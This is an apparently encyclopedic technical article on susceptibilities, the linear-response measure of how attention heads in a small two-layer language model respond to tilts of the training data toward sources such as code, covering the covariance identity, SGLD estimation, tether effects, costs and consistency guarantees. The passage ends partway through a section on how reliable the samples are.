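# Susceptibilities: how a language model's components respond to shifts in the data distribution

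## Background: the small model, its training stages and the local posterior

A susceptibility is a number that measures how much the behaviour of one part of a trained language model would change if the data shifted slightly toward something in particular, such as computer code or legal text. The word comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes in a weak external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*, as a tool for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Most of the detailed results concern one small language model, which researchers, mostly at the research organisation Timaeus, have studied in a series of papers since 2024.

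### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces). Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Write x for the tokens so far (the context), y for the token that actually follows, and w for the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The per-token loss is then

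ℓ(w) = −log p(y | x, w),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. Training changes the weights step by step so as to lower the average of this loss over a large body of text. Researchers save the weights at intervals along the way, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

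The text comes from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection drawn from many sources, including web pages, GitHub code, patents, court opinions, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, technical forums and the Enron emails. The data distribution q is a weighted average of the distributions of these sources. A tilt of the data is a small change in the weights, such as a little more code and a little less of everything else, which gives a slightly different q.

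### The model and its sixteen heads

The susceptibility papers reuse a model that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with only two layers of eight attention heads each. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to a running vector that later parts of the network take as input. Ordinary transformers also have MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) between the attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues left these out so they could compare their results with earlier interpretability research, which had found understandable circuits in two-layer models without MLP layers.

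The model has 3,355,016 weights. The one-layer version has 3,091,336, so a layer of eight heads accounts for about 264,000 weights and a single head for about 33,000, or 1% of the model. Most of the weights outside the heads are in the tables that convert tokens and positions into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The susceptibility papers mainly study the heads, which hold about a sixth of the weights.

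The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, which Hoogland and colleagues got by truncating the roughly 50,000-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces, so "wavelength" becomes "wa", "vel", "ength". Training ran for 50,000 steps on a filtered subset of the Pile, with 100 contexts of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 5 billion tokens in total. A run took around six hours on one GPU, so it was practical to repeat. The susceptibility papers use four training runs, or seeds, with the same architecture and training distribution but different random starting weights and batch order.

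Heads are labelled by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sorted the sixteen heads of seed 1 by what they do. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, which attend strongly and systematically to the token just before the current one. Head 0:5 is a current-token head, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. They classed the rest as multigram heads, because deleting such a head mostly damages the prediction of multigrams, common token sequences whose members need not be adjacent. In layer 1 these are heads 1:0 to 1:5. The class is mixed, and head 1:5, for example, specialises in matching closing brackets to opening ones.

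Head labels do not carry over from one seed to another. Seed 2 has a single induction head, 1:0, and seed 4 has two, 1:1 and 1:3. A statement about "head 1:6" therefore applies to only one training run, though a head's role, such as induction, can recur across seeds.

The induction heads work with previous-token heads in the layer below to form the induction circuit. Suppose a story contains "black cat" and "black" appears again later (treating each word as one token). At each position, a previous-token head records in the running vector which token came before, so the record at "cat" is "black". At the second "black", an induction head compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at "cat" matches, so the head attends there and raises the probability that the next token is "cat".

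Since the circuit works from the context, it also helps with names that are rare in the training data. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. After the circuit has formed, the model predicts the pieces of "Dursley" much better once the name has appeared. The idealised circuit does not include a current-token head, but Baker and colleagues count the current-token head 0:5 as a member because it responds along with the others.

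### The local posterior and the local learning coefficient

A susceptibility depends on what happens to the loss when the weights move a little away from where training left them. To make "a little" precise, take a checkpoint with weights w* and let L_n(w) be the average loss over n samples of data. The local posterior is the probability distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² ).

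The local posterior's first term makes weights with a high loss exponentially unlikely. Its second term makes weights far from w* unlikely whatever their loss. The number γ sets how strongly the second term penalizes distance from w*, and nβ sets how strongly the first penalizes a rise in loss. When β is 1 and the second term is treated as a prior, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior after n samples. Researchers use the distribution to study nearby versions of the model that are almost as good as the checkpoint, not to train the model. In practice, they draw samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent.

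The local learning coefficient, or LLC, compresses that neighbourhood into one number. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Consider all the weights near w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than some tolerance t, and let vol(t) be the volume they fill. Then

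λ(w*) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ] as t → 0.

Each time the tolerance halves, the volume of good-enough weights shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power λ. For a model with one weight and the loss w², the good-enough weights fill an interval of length 2√t. Halving t divides this length by √2, so λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴ the same calculation gives 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If all d weights of a model behaved quadratically, λ would be d/2, so the LLC is something like a count of effective parameters. A low value means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss, and in that sense the solution is simple.

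λ measures how the volume scales as the tolerance goes to zero, and it does not depend on curvature. The loss 100w² is much steeper than w² but has the same λ, so it is misleading to think of λ as the width of a valley.

The estimate is nβ times the average amount by which the loss of weights drawn from the local posterior exceeds the loss at w*. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually is not. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout the run as long as the tether was tight enough, and they leave the reason as an open problem. In 2024 Wang and colleagues could not vouch for the estimated values in a transformer, but they had reason to believe that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient probably is too.

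Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of each head separately throughout training, keeping all the other weights frozen. A standard clustering algorithm, using only the shapes of the sixteen resulting curves, grouped the heads in the same way as the sorting by behaviour. The curves for 1:6 and 1:7 end at nearly the same value on the ordinary data, but on code the curve for 1:6 is well above the one for 1:7. The predictions that got worse without 1:6 also had more to do with punctuation and syntax than those that got worse without 1:7. The susceptibility developed directly from this single-head estimate, since the observable that Baker and colleagues track is the same rise in loss when only one component's weights vary.

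### Five stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole model at checkpoints during training. They smoothed the resulting curve and took its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because change slows down as training proceeds. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or nearly did at a flat spot in an otherwise steady climb.

The reason for this approach comes from Bayesian statistics. In Watanabe's theory, the posterior trades off accuracy against complexity, and as data accumulate it can jump from a simple solution with a higher loss to a more complex one with a lower loss. A plateau in the LLC would then be a pause at one solution between two such jumps. Gradient training is not Bayesian updating, so this is an analogy, and the names of the stages need support from independent measurements, which four of the five have.

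During stage LM1, from step 0 to step 900, the model learns bigrams, that is, which token tends to follow which. Its predictions come closest to the pair frequencies of the training data around step 900, when they are 0.3 nats (the unit of the loss above) from the best possible score.

LM2, from step 900 to step 6,500, is the multigram stage. The loss on common three- and four-token sequences falls faster than the loss on ordinary text. The model also begins to use token positions. Blanking out the position information makes almost no difference before step 900 but worsens the model's predictions from then on.

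The previous-token heads form in LM3, from step 6,500 to step 8,500, when 0:1 and 0:4 start attending more to the preceding token. The LLC falls during this stage, so by this measure the model gets simpler while it acquires a new mechanism. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which models learn by moving to more complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues only guess that it is related to interaction between heads.

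The induction heads develop during stage LM4, from step 8,500 to step 17,000. On random sequences with a planted repeat, heads 1:6 and 1:7 increasingly attend from the repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. Over the same steps, the model gets much better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, the standard sign that it is using the context.

LM5 covers the remaining two thirds of the run, from step 17,000 to the end at 50,000, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during this stage. However, Wang and colleagues found that between step 8,500 and the end of training, multigrams that layer 0 had handled migrate to layer 1, while the multigram heads of layer 0 increasingly take on a supporting role. This process is gradual and continues from LM4 into LM5.

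A structure can begin to form before the stage named after it. In LM2, the heads that later make up the induction circuit begin to read from and write to the same part of the running vector, thousands of steps before any of them behaves like an induction head.

The exact positions of the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau. But all five training runs that Hoogland and colleagues compared show LM1 to LM4, although LM5 splits further in three of them. The one-layer model also reaches its best bigram score at step 900, but its LLC curve has an extra plateau before then, which is a reason not to read too much into the number of stages. These results don't establish that changes in the LLC cause the changes in behaviour, a question Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work. Susceptibility papers also use slightly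 different boundaries. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) ends LM3 at step 9,000 and LM4 at step 17,500, a few hundred steps after the boundaries in the original analysis.

### Types of token

Baker and colleagues used simple rules to sort tokens into types so that they could describe what a head responds to. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses eight of these types.

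| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word start | a space followed by letters, in one token | " The" |
| Word part | letters only, and not a word end | "im" in "eliminate," (split "el", "im", "inate") |
| Word end | letters only, with a formatting token, delimiter or space next | "inate" in "eliminate," |
| Induction | the second token of an uncommon pair that already occurred in the context | the second "cat" in "black cat … black cat" |
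| Spacing | nothing but spaces, newlines, tabs and the like | a newline |
| Delimiter | a bracket, alone or fused with other marks | ");" |
| Formatting | punctuation and other marks that structure a document | a comma |
| Numeric | digits, apart from any spaces | "2024" |

Whether a token counts as a word part, a word end or an induction token depends on the surrounding text, so the same token can change type from one place to the next. The other types depend only on the token itself. A token can also have more than one type, for example when it both ends a word and completes a repeated pair.

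The induction rule is the strictest. The pair must be uncommon, meaning that its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time, as estimated from samples of the Pile. The rule also excludes pairs containing any of about a dozen very frequent tokens, including the comma, "and" and "the". This rules out "the cat … the cat", even though *Embryology of a Language Model* gives it as an example. Without these conditions, a head that had only memorised common bigrams would also score on induction tokens.

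*Structural Inference* organises its main results around six token types, omitting the formatting and numeric ones, and counts only closing brackets as delimiters. Its percentages are therefore not always comparable with those of the later paper. Because the vocabulary is truncated, many sentences contain spaces as separate tokens, not joined to the following word. Spacing tokens are the most frequent type in GitHub code.

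## Definition: the response of a component to a small tilt of the data

### The tilt, the observable and the derivative

Let q be the training distribution and q' the probe distribution, for instance the distribution of GitHub code. Tilting the data toward the probe means replacing q with the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq',

where h is a number between 0 and 1. At h = 0.01, one sample in a hundred comes from the probe source and the rest come from the ordinary data. Write L(w) for the average loss over all of q and L'(w) for the average loss over q'. A loss over a mixture is the same mixture of losses, so the loss on the tilted data is

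L_h(w) = L(w) + h · ΔL(w), with ΔL(w) = L'(w) − L(w).

In what follows, the probe enters only through ΔL, the probe loss minus the ordinary loss. If q' equals q, then ΔL is zero and so is every susceptibility.

The next ingredient is the observable, a function of the weights whose average one tracks. Take a component C, such as head 1:6, and split the weights into v, the weights inside C, and u, all the others. At the checkpoint they have the values v* and u*. The observable that Baker and colleagues use is

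φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)].

The bracket is the rise in loss relative to the checkpoint. The factor in front is a Dirac delta, which is zero unless u equals u* and integrates to one. An average of φ_C therefore includes only versions of the model in which every weight outside C has its trained value. For head 1:6, about 33,000 weights vary and the other 3.3 million stay fixed.

Now write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of an observable φ over the local posterior that has L_h in place of the ordinary loss. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the tilt begins:

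χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

The factor 1/nβ is included for convenience and cancels in the derivation below. The tilt changes only the posterior. The L inside the bracket of φ_C remains the ordinary loss for every value of h, which is important for the relation to the LLC.

The definition uses the loss over the whole distribution, not the loss L_n over a finite sample. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory, that L_h changes smoothly with h, whereas a fixed finite sample does not allow such a continuous change. Estimating the susceptibility does use a finite sample.

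Baker and colleagues urge caution in comparing the magnitudes of susceptibilities across probes. The scale of h is arbitrary, and measuring the tilt in different units multiplies every susceptibility by a constant. A probe that is very unlike the training data can produce large values just because the same change in h shifts the data further. Multiplying by a positive constant does not change a susceptibility's sign.

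*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) later generalized this definition. The family q_h can be any smooth path of distributions, and the derivative can be taken partway along the path as well as at its start.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Taken literally, the definition asks for a new posterior for each tilt. An identity from statistics removes the need. Write the posterior average as a ratio,

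⟨φ⟩_h = N(h) / Z(h),

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) · π(w) dw,

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβ · L_h(w)) · π(w) dw,

where π(w) is the tether, exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), which doesn't involve h. The tilt appears only in the exponential, and L_h equals L + hΔL, so differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ · ΔL(w). At h = 0 this gives

N'(0) = −nβ · Z(0) · ⟨φ ΔL⟩ and Z'(0) = −nβ · Z(0) · ⟨ΔL⟩,

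where averages without a subscript are over the untilted posterior. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N'/Z − (N/Z)(Z'/Z), which comes to

−nβ · ( ⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The right-hand side involves only the untilted posterior, so one can estimate the response without retraining the model on tilted data or sampling from a tilted posterior. To estimate how the model would respond to more code, one samples weights near the checkpoint under the ordinary data and measures how the loss on code, relative to the ordinary loss, covaries with the observable. The same samples work for any number of probes, because a new probe only requires evaluating a new loss at the sampled weights. A new component needs its own samples, because a different set of weights is frozen.

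One could instead estimate ⟨φ⟩ with and without the tilt and subtract. But with a small h the two averages are nearly equal, so sampling noise can easily be larger than their difference, and with a large h the result is no longer the rate of change at h = 0.

Elliott and Murfet trace this identity to the statistician Paul Gustafson's work in the 1990s on how sensitive posterior averages are to individual data points. A companion paper, Elliott and Murfet's *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), proves it for a wider class of observables, including ones that, like φ_C, are concentrated on a slice of the weight space. Physicists usually call the identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which concerns reward models (models that score a language model's answers), uses a stricter name, the static fluctuation–response relation.

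The covariance also has a practical advantage over the classical influence function, which estimates how a statistic changes when a data point is upweighted. The influence function requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In neural networks, the Hessian typically has directions of zero curvature and therefore no inverse, but the covariance is still well defined.

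The susceptibility is computed without retraining and describes a shift in the local posterior around one fixed checkpoint. A network that actually trains on tilted data moves along a path that depends on its optimiser and its history. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts susceptibilities with a method in which researchers perturb the optimiser and then observe what the network does as training continues. The susceptibility calculation includes no continued training to check against, so whether it predicts the effect of real training is an empirical question.

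### The magnetic analogy

A weak magnetic field tends to align the atomic spins in a piece of iron. The magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which the iron's magnetisation changes with the field, and it is likewise proportional to a covariance that one can measure without the field. The network's weights correspond to the spins, the loss to the energy, the tilt h to the field, and the observable to the magnetisation.

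Physicists use such responses to study the inside of a material they cannot take apart. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins divided down the middle by a wall with a single gap. They pick one spin in the left half and compute its covariance with the total magnetisation of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the ratio of the left covariance to the right peaks above 25, which reveals the wall. Near the temperature at which the magnet orders, the ratio falls toward 1 and no longer reveals it. How strongly the magnet fluctuates therefore affects what this method can detect, and in a network the settings nβ and γ control the fluctuations.

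### A model with one weight

The following example, which does not come from the papers, uses a model with a single weight w, trained to w* = 0. The ordinary loss is aw²/2 and the probe loss is bw + cw²/2, so a and c are the curvatures of the two losses and b is the slope of the probe loss at the checkpoint. There is no other weight to freeze, and for now there is no tether.

The local posterior is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(nβa). The observable and the loss difference are

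φ = aw²/2 and ΔL = bw + (c − a)w²/2.

The covariance of w² with w is zero, because the distribution is symmetric, and the variance of w² is twice the square of the variance of w. Hence

χ = −(a(c − a)/4) · 2/(nβa)² = −(c − a) / (2a(nβ)²).

With nβ = 30 and a = 2, a probe with curvature c = 6 has a susceptibility of −0.00111, and a probe with c = 1 has a susceptibility of +0.00028.

χ depends on the curvature of the probe loss but not on the slope b. The tilt moves the centre of the posterior to about −hb/a, but φ is flat at its minimum, so a shift proportional to h changes the average of φ only in proportion to h². When the probe loss curves more steeply than the ordinary loss, the tilt narrows the posterior and lowers the average rise in the ordinary loss, so χ is negative. When the probe loss is flatter, the posterior widens and χ is positive.

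The tether shrinks these values toward zero without changing their signs. With a tether of strength γ, the formula becomes −a(c − a)/(2(nβa + γ)²). Baker and colleagues use γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which shrinks the value for c = 6 by a factor of 36, to −0.00003.

### A component inside a larger model

With more weights, freezing makes the covariance less simple than the formula suggests. Write K(w) for the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), and ⟨·⟩_C for an average with everything outside C frozen. Working through the delta function, Elliott and Murfet obtain, up to a positive constant that depends only on the component,

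χ_C = −( ⟨K ΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C · ⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The first two averages let only the component vary, but the last lets the entire model vary because it comes from the normalising constant Z(h), which is an integral over all the weights. Baker and colleagues leave out the positive constant factor when they estimate the quantity, and dividing each head's values by their standard deviation would remove it anyway.

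Rearranging the terms separates two effects:

χ_C = −Cov_C[K, ΔL] + ⟨K⟩_C · ( ⟨ΔL⟩ − ⟨ΔL⟩_C ).

The first term is the covariance when only the component's weights vary. The second depends on how the probe loss responds to all the other weights. Suppose the one-weight model above gains a second weight outside the component, with the same curvatures, a = 2 and c = 6. The component's own covariance still contributes −0.00111, but the outside weight adds 0.00056. With two such outside weights the contributions cancel, and with three the susceptibility is positive. The outside weights raise the susceptibility because a tilt toward a more steeply curved probe also narrows the posterior in those weights. This puts more of the probability near their frozen values, and φ_C includes only the probability there.

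For a given probe, the average rise of ΔL when the whole model varies is the same for every head, and ⟨K⟩_C is positive at a minimum. This part of the second effect therefore shifts the susceptibilities of all heads in the same direction, by different amounts, so a head's raw susceptibility depends partly on the rest of the model. Elliott and Murfet describe a later procedure that also subtracts, for each data point, the mean across components, which removes whatever part of the shift is equal across components.

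### Is it a rate of change of the LLC?

Baker and colleagues suggest thinking of the susceptibility as "a kind of 'rate of change'" of the LLC. The idea is natural because the observable measures K, and the LLC estimate is nβ times the average of K. If it were right, a negative susceptibility would mean that a component gets simpler as the data tilt toward the probe.

In their appendix D.3, the observable also depends on the tilt, so the bracket becomes L_h(w) − L_h(w*). The average of this bracket under the tilted posterior is, up to a factor of nβ, the LLC estimate for the tilted data. They therefore describe a finite-difference version of the susceptibility as "related to" the change in the LLC per unit of tilt, divided by (nβ)².

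But the observable in their definition doesn't depend on the tilt. (Their proof of the covariance identity does write the observable with a subscript h, and then differentiates only the posterior.) Letting the observable move adds a term to the derivative. If λ_h is the LLC estimate on the tilted data, with all weights free to vary, the product rule gives

(1/(nβ)²) · dλ_h/dh = χ + ⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)⟩ / nβ.

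In the one-weight example, the average of ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*) is (c − a)/(2nβa), so the extra term is (c − a)/(2a(nβ)²), which equals −χ. The two terms cancel, so the LLC doesn't change even though the susceptibility is nonzero. The LLC has to stay at 1/2 because the LLC of a loss with positive curvature in its one weight always has that value.

With the tether, the cancellation is no longer exact, but the interpretation still fails. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a = 2, the LLC estimate is only 0.083, because the tether stops the weight from moving as far as the loss would allow. For the probe with c = 6, this estimate increases with the tilt at an initial rate of 0.14 per unit of h, while the susceptibility is negative.

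The primer by Elliott and Murfet treats the point in two ways that don't fit together. They describe the susceptibility of K as measuring the response of the model's overall complexity to changes in the data. They also derive a formula for it at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. To leading order,

χ ≈ −(1/(2(nβ)²)) · [ Σ_i (c_i − a_i)/a_i − Σ_i (b_i/a_i) · Σ_j T_ijj/a_j ].

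Here a_i and c_i are the curvatures of the ordinary and the probe loss in direction i, b_i is the slope of the probe loss, and T collects the third derivatives of the ordinary loss, which are nonzero when the valley is asymmetric. With one weight and no third derivative, the formula reduces to the result above. The slope b dropped out of that example only because its valley was symmetric.

It follows that if the loss is exactly quadratic, the LLC does not respond to data perturbations at leading order. The susceptibility can still be nonzero at that order because it contains the first sum. Combining this formula with the primer's formula for simple averages shows that the extra term cancels the susceptibility to leading order at every minimum of this kind, including the terms with third derivatives.

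They set the first sum aside because, they argue, it averages to zero over the training distribution and so carries no structural information. On that view, the structured susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues measured are direct evidence that the third derivatives are not zero. This is a weak reason, because the second sum also averages to zero, since the average slope over the training data is zero at a minimum of the loss. Differences in curvature can also produce structure on their own. For example, the probes with c = 6 and c = 1 have susceptibilities of opposite sign in a model with no third derivative.

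Real networks have directions of zero curvature, where the LLC can change with the data. For example, if the ordinary loss is w⁴ and the probe loss is w², the untilted LLC is 1/4, and any positive tilt raises it to 1/2. At nβ = 30, without a tether, the susceptibility is −0.00075, so it is negative even though the tilt raises the LLC.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

This analysis assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that a trained checkpoint is only approximately one, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may be further from one. The ordinary loss and the observable then both have a nonzero slope at w*. For two such functions, Elliott and Murfet's formula gives a covariance of order 1/nβ, proportional to the product of the slopes divided by the curvature. The curvature terms above are of order 1/(nβ)², so the effect of a modest slope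 can outweigh them.

In the one-weight model, a small slope in the ordinary loss is enough for the probe loss's slope to change the sign of the susceptibility. The settings are still nβ = 30, γ = 300, a = 2 and c = 6, but training now stops early, at a point where the ordinary loss has a slope of 0.1. The susceptibility is −0.00023 if the probe loss has a slope of +1 at that point, and +0.00023 if the slope is −1. At the minimum it was −0.00003 whatever the slope of the probe loss. The probe's slope matters here because the tether keeps the posterior from moving to the minimum, where the slope term would vanish.

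At such a checkpoint, the slope term is negative when the slopes of L and ΔL agree. In that case, a small step downhill on the ordinary loss lowers the probe loss more than it lowers the ordinary loss. The slope term is likely to be largest while the model is still learning quickly.

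## Estimating susceptibilities at a checkpoint

The covariance formula requires weights sampled from the local posterior around the checkpoint, and the model's losses at each sample. Only one of the formula's three averages is taken with the whole model free to vary, so the samples come from two kinds of SGLD chain.

### The procedure

Baker and colleagues estimate the susceptibility of a component C at a checkpoint w* in five steps.

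1. Localise the posterior. Choose nβ and γ, so that the Gaussian penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² keeps the samples near the checkpoint.
2. Run several chains in which only the weights v of the component move. Each chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step replaces v with

   v − (ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇L_m(v) + γ(v − v*) ] + √ε · ξ,

   where ε is the step size, ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, and ξ is fresh standard normal noise.
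3. Run further chains with the same update in which all the weights move. One set of these serves every component.
4. At each draw, record the ordinary loss and the loss on each probe.
5. Combine the records in the estimator below.

In step 2, the gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the tether pulls them back toward v*, and the noise keeps them moving. Over many steps, the chain should visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

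Write D for the probe loss minus the ordinary loss at a given draw, and K, as before, for the rise in ordinary loss. The estimator is

χ̂ = −mean_C(K · D) + mean_C(K) · mean_all(D).

The averages marked C are over chains in which only the component moves. The average marked "all" is over chains in which everything moves, and those chains are used only for this average. Noise in mean_all(D) therefore shifts every head's estimate for that probe in the same direction, which can change an estimate's sign.

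For a whole source such as GitHub code, Baker and colleagues compute D from a mixed dataset in which every tenth context comes from the probe (a mixture share δh of 0.1) and the rest come from the training data. D is the loss on this mixture minus the ordinary loss, which is about a tenth of ΔL, so the whole-source values are about a tenth of the susceptibility as defined, by the same factor for every source. A batch of 64 contexts contains only about six from the probe, so each recorded D depends on very little probe text.

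For a single token, D is the loss on that token minus the ordinary loss, with no mixing. A transformer predicts every position of a context in one pass, so 160 contexts with 1,023 predictions each give 163,680 tokens per source.

### The published settings and the effect of the tether

| Setting | Whole sources | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tether strength γ | 300 | 300 |
| nβ | 30 | 30 |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.001 |
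| Chains | 4 | 4 |
| Draws | 200 | 100 |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 |
| Mixture share δh | 0.1 | not used |

Baker and colleagues took most of these values from the earlier work on single-head LLCs. They ran the whole-source version at 29 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 49,900, and the single-token version only at step 49,900.

The tether is strong compared with the loss, so it shrank the one-weight example's susceptibility of −0.00111 (for a = 2 and c = 6) by a factor of 36. The weight's posterior variance is 1/(nβa + γ), which falls from 1/60 to 1/360 when γ rises from 0 to 300, and the susceptibility is proportional to the square of this variance.

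The size of this reduction depends on the curvature, so the later step of dividing each head's values by their standard deviation does not fully correct for it. The tether outweighs the loss in every direction whose curvature a is below γ/nβ, which is 10 here. Suppose another weight has a = 20 and c = 60. Without a tether its susceptibility is also −0.00111. With γ = 300 it is −0.00049, sixteen times the value for the flatter weight. Elliott and Murfet's formulas, which have no tether, give the most influence to the flattest directions of the loss, but a strong tether removes almost all of that influence.

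The tether can reverse the sign of a component's susceptibility when the component has several weights. For example, one weight might have a = 2 and a probe loss that is flat in that direction (c = 0), while another has a = 20 and c = 28. Without the tether, they contribute +0.00056 and −0.00022, so the susceptibility is positive. With γ = 300, they contribute +0.00002 and −0.00010, so it is negative, and dividing by a standard deviation can't change it back.

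It may be better to treat γ as part of the definition of what is being measured than as a source of error. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) calls the localisation radius, which plays the role of γ, a "scale index" because it selects the scale at which one examines the loss. It calls chain length a "consistency control" because a longer chain should only bring the estimate closer to the correct value for that scale. On this view, two groups that use different values of γ are measuring different quantities.

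Baker and colleagues sensibly hold γ fixed across checkpoints, but a head's raw susceptibility can grow during training even where the untethered value would have stayed the same. This can happen if the loss gets steeper around the head, because the tether then suppresses its susceptibility less.

### Cost

Baker and colleagues put the cost for one checkpoint at about

mC(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of SGLD draws (not the component, in this formula), T is the time for a training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the time for a forward pass, which computes the loss without a gradient. They describe C as roughly constant, on the order of 100. Each draw costs one training step to move the weights and one forward pass per probe to record the losses. A training step usually takes about as long as three forward passes, so with the thirteen single-source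 datasets used here, evaluating the probes accounts for about four fifths of the time.

The factor m adds the most compute, because every component needs its own chains. The whole-source run on the small model covered its sixteen heads at 29 checkpoints and took about 200 GPU-hours, with ten A100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) running for about 20 hours each. Baker and colleagues expect the total compute for an analysis to end up comparable to that for training, since they space checkpoints roughly logarithmically and a longer run adds few of them. For this model the analysis took far more compute than training, which needed only about six hours on one GPU.

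The single-token run used sixteen A100s for 50 hours each, a total of 800 GPU-hours for one checkpoint in each of four seeds, or 200 per checkpoint. At that rate, a single-token analysis of all 29 checkpoints in one seed would take 5,800 GPU-hours, an estimate calculated here and not reported in the paper.

Baker and colleagues also ran the method on two models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile. Covering all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or about $5 and $13 per head. At those rates, 29 checkpoints would cost $58,000 and $145,000, though they did not spend these amounts. They have preliminary evidence that a subset of the heads would preserve most of the signal, and they see no theoretical or practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* has since applied the same localised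 posterior and SGLD update to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters.

### What the consistency theorems guarantee

In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet prove that the finite-sample estimate of a susceptibility is consistent. If the sample size n goes to infinity in such a way that nβ also goes to infinity while β goes to zero, the difference between the estimate and the susceptibility defined on the whole data distribution converges to zero in probability. Watanabe's choice β = 1/log n satisfies both limits. Under somewhat stronger conditions the expected difference also goes to zero, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased.

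The theorem has several assumptions:

- The data points are independent draws from the data distribution.
- The weights lie in a bounded, closed region, and the log-likelihood is an analytic function of them, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Softmax attention is analytic, so the small model plausibly qualifies. A network with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, would not.
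- The log-likelihood ratio and the data perturbation have finite fourth moments.
- The observable has "relatively finite variance". For the component loss, this means that the average squared change in the per-sample loss is at most a constant times the average change. The condition is known to hold when the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, which a two-layer transformer can't do for the Pile.
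- The posterior samples are exact, and there are as many of them as one likes.

The published settings are far from the theorem's limit, in which nβ grows while the prior stays fixed, so that the prior eventually stops mattering. In practice the tether takes the place of the prior, and with nβ = 30 and γ = 300 it still dominates in every direction with a curvature below 10.

The theorem also guarantees little for this observable, because it concerns the absolute error, and the susceptibility of a component's loss goes to zero in the same limit. In the one-weight example without a tether, it falls as 1/(nβ)². A procedure that always returned zero would therefore also be consistent in this sense. After standardisation, the error matters relative to the size of the susceptibility. The theorem does not bound the relative error of the covariance, although the lemmas behind it do compare the leading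 terms of the separate averages, which is closer to what a user needs.

Using the covariance under the finite-sample posterior also has a justification that needs no limit. In their primer, Elliott and Murfet show that this covariance is, up to a factor of −β, exactly the rate at which the observable's average changes when a single data point gets slightly more weight. This holds for any model and any sample size. A researcher who only wants to know how the posterior for this dataset responds to reweighting this dataset doesn't need the population version, but still needs accurate samples.

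### How reliable the samples are

Elliott and Murfet's theorems leave out the errors of SGLD itself, which come from the finite step size, the finite length of the chains and the correlation between successive draws. They cite a 2016 analysis by Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh showing that SGLD with a constant step size settles on a slightly wrong distribution, however long it runs.

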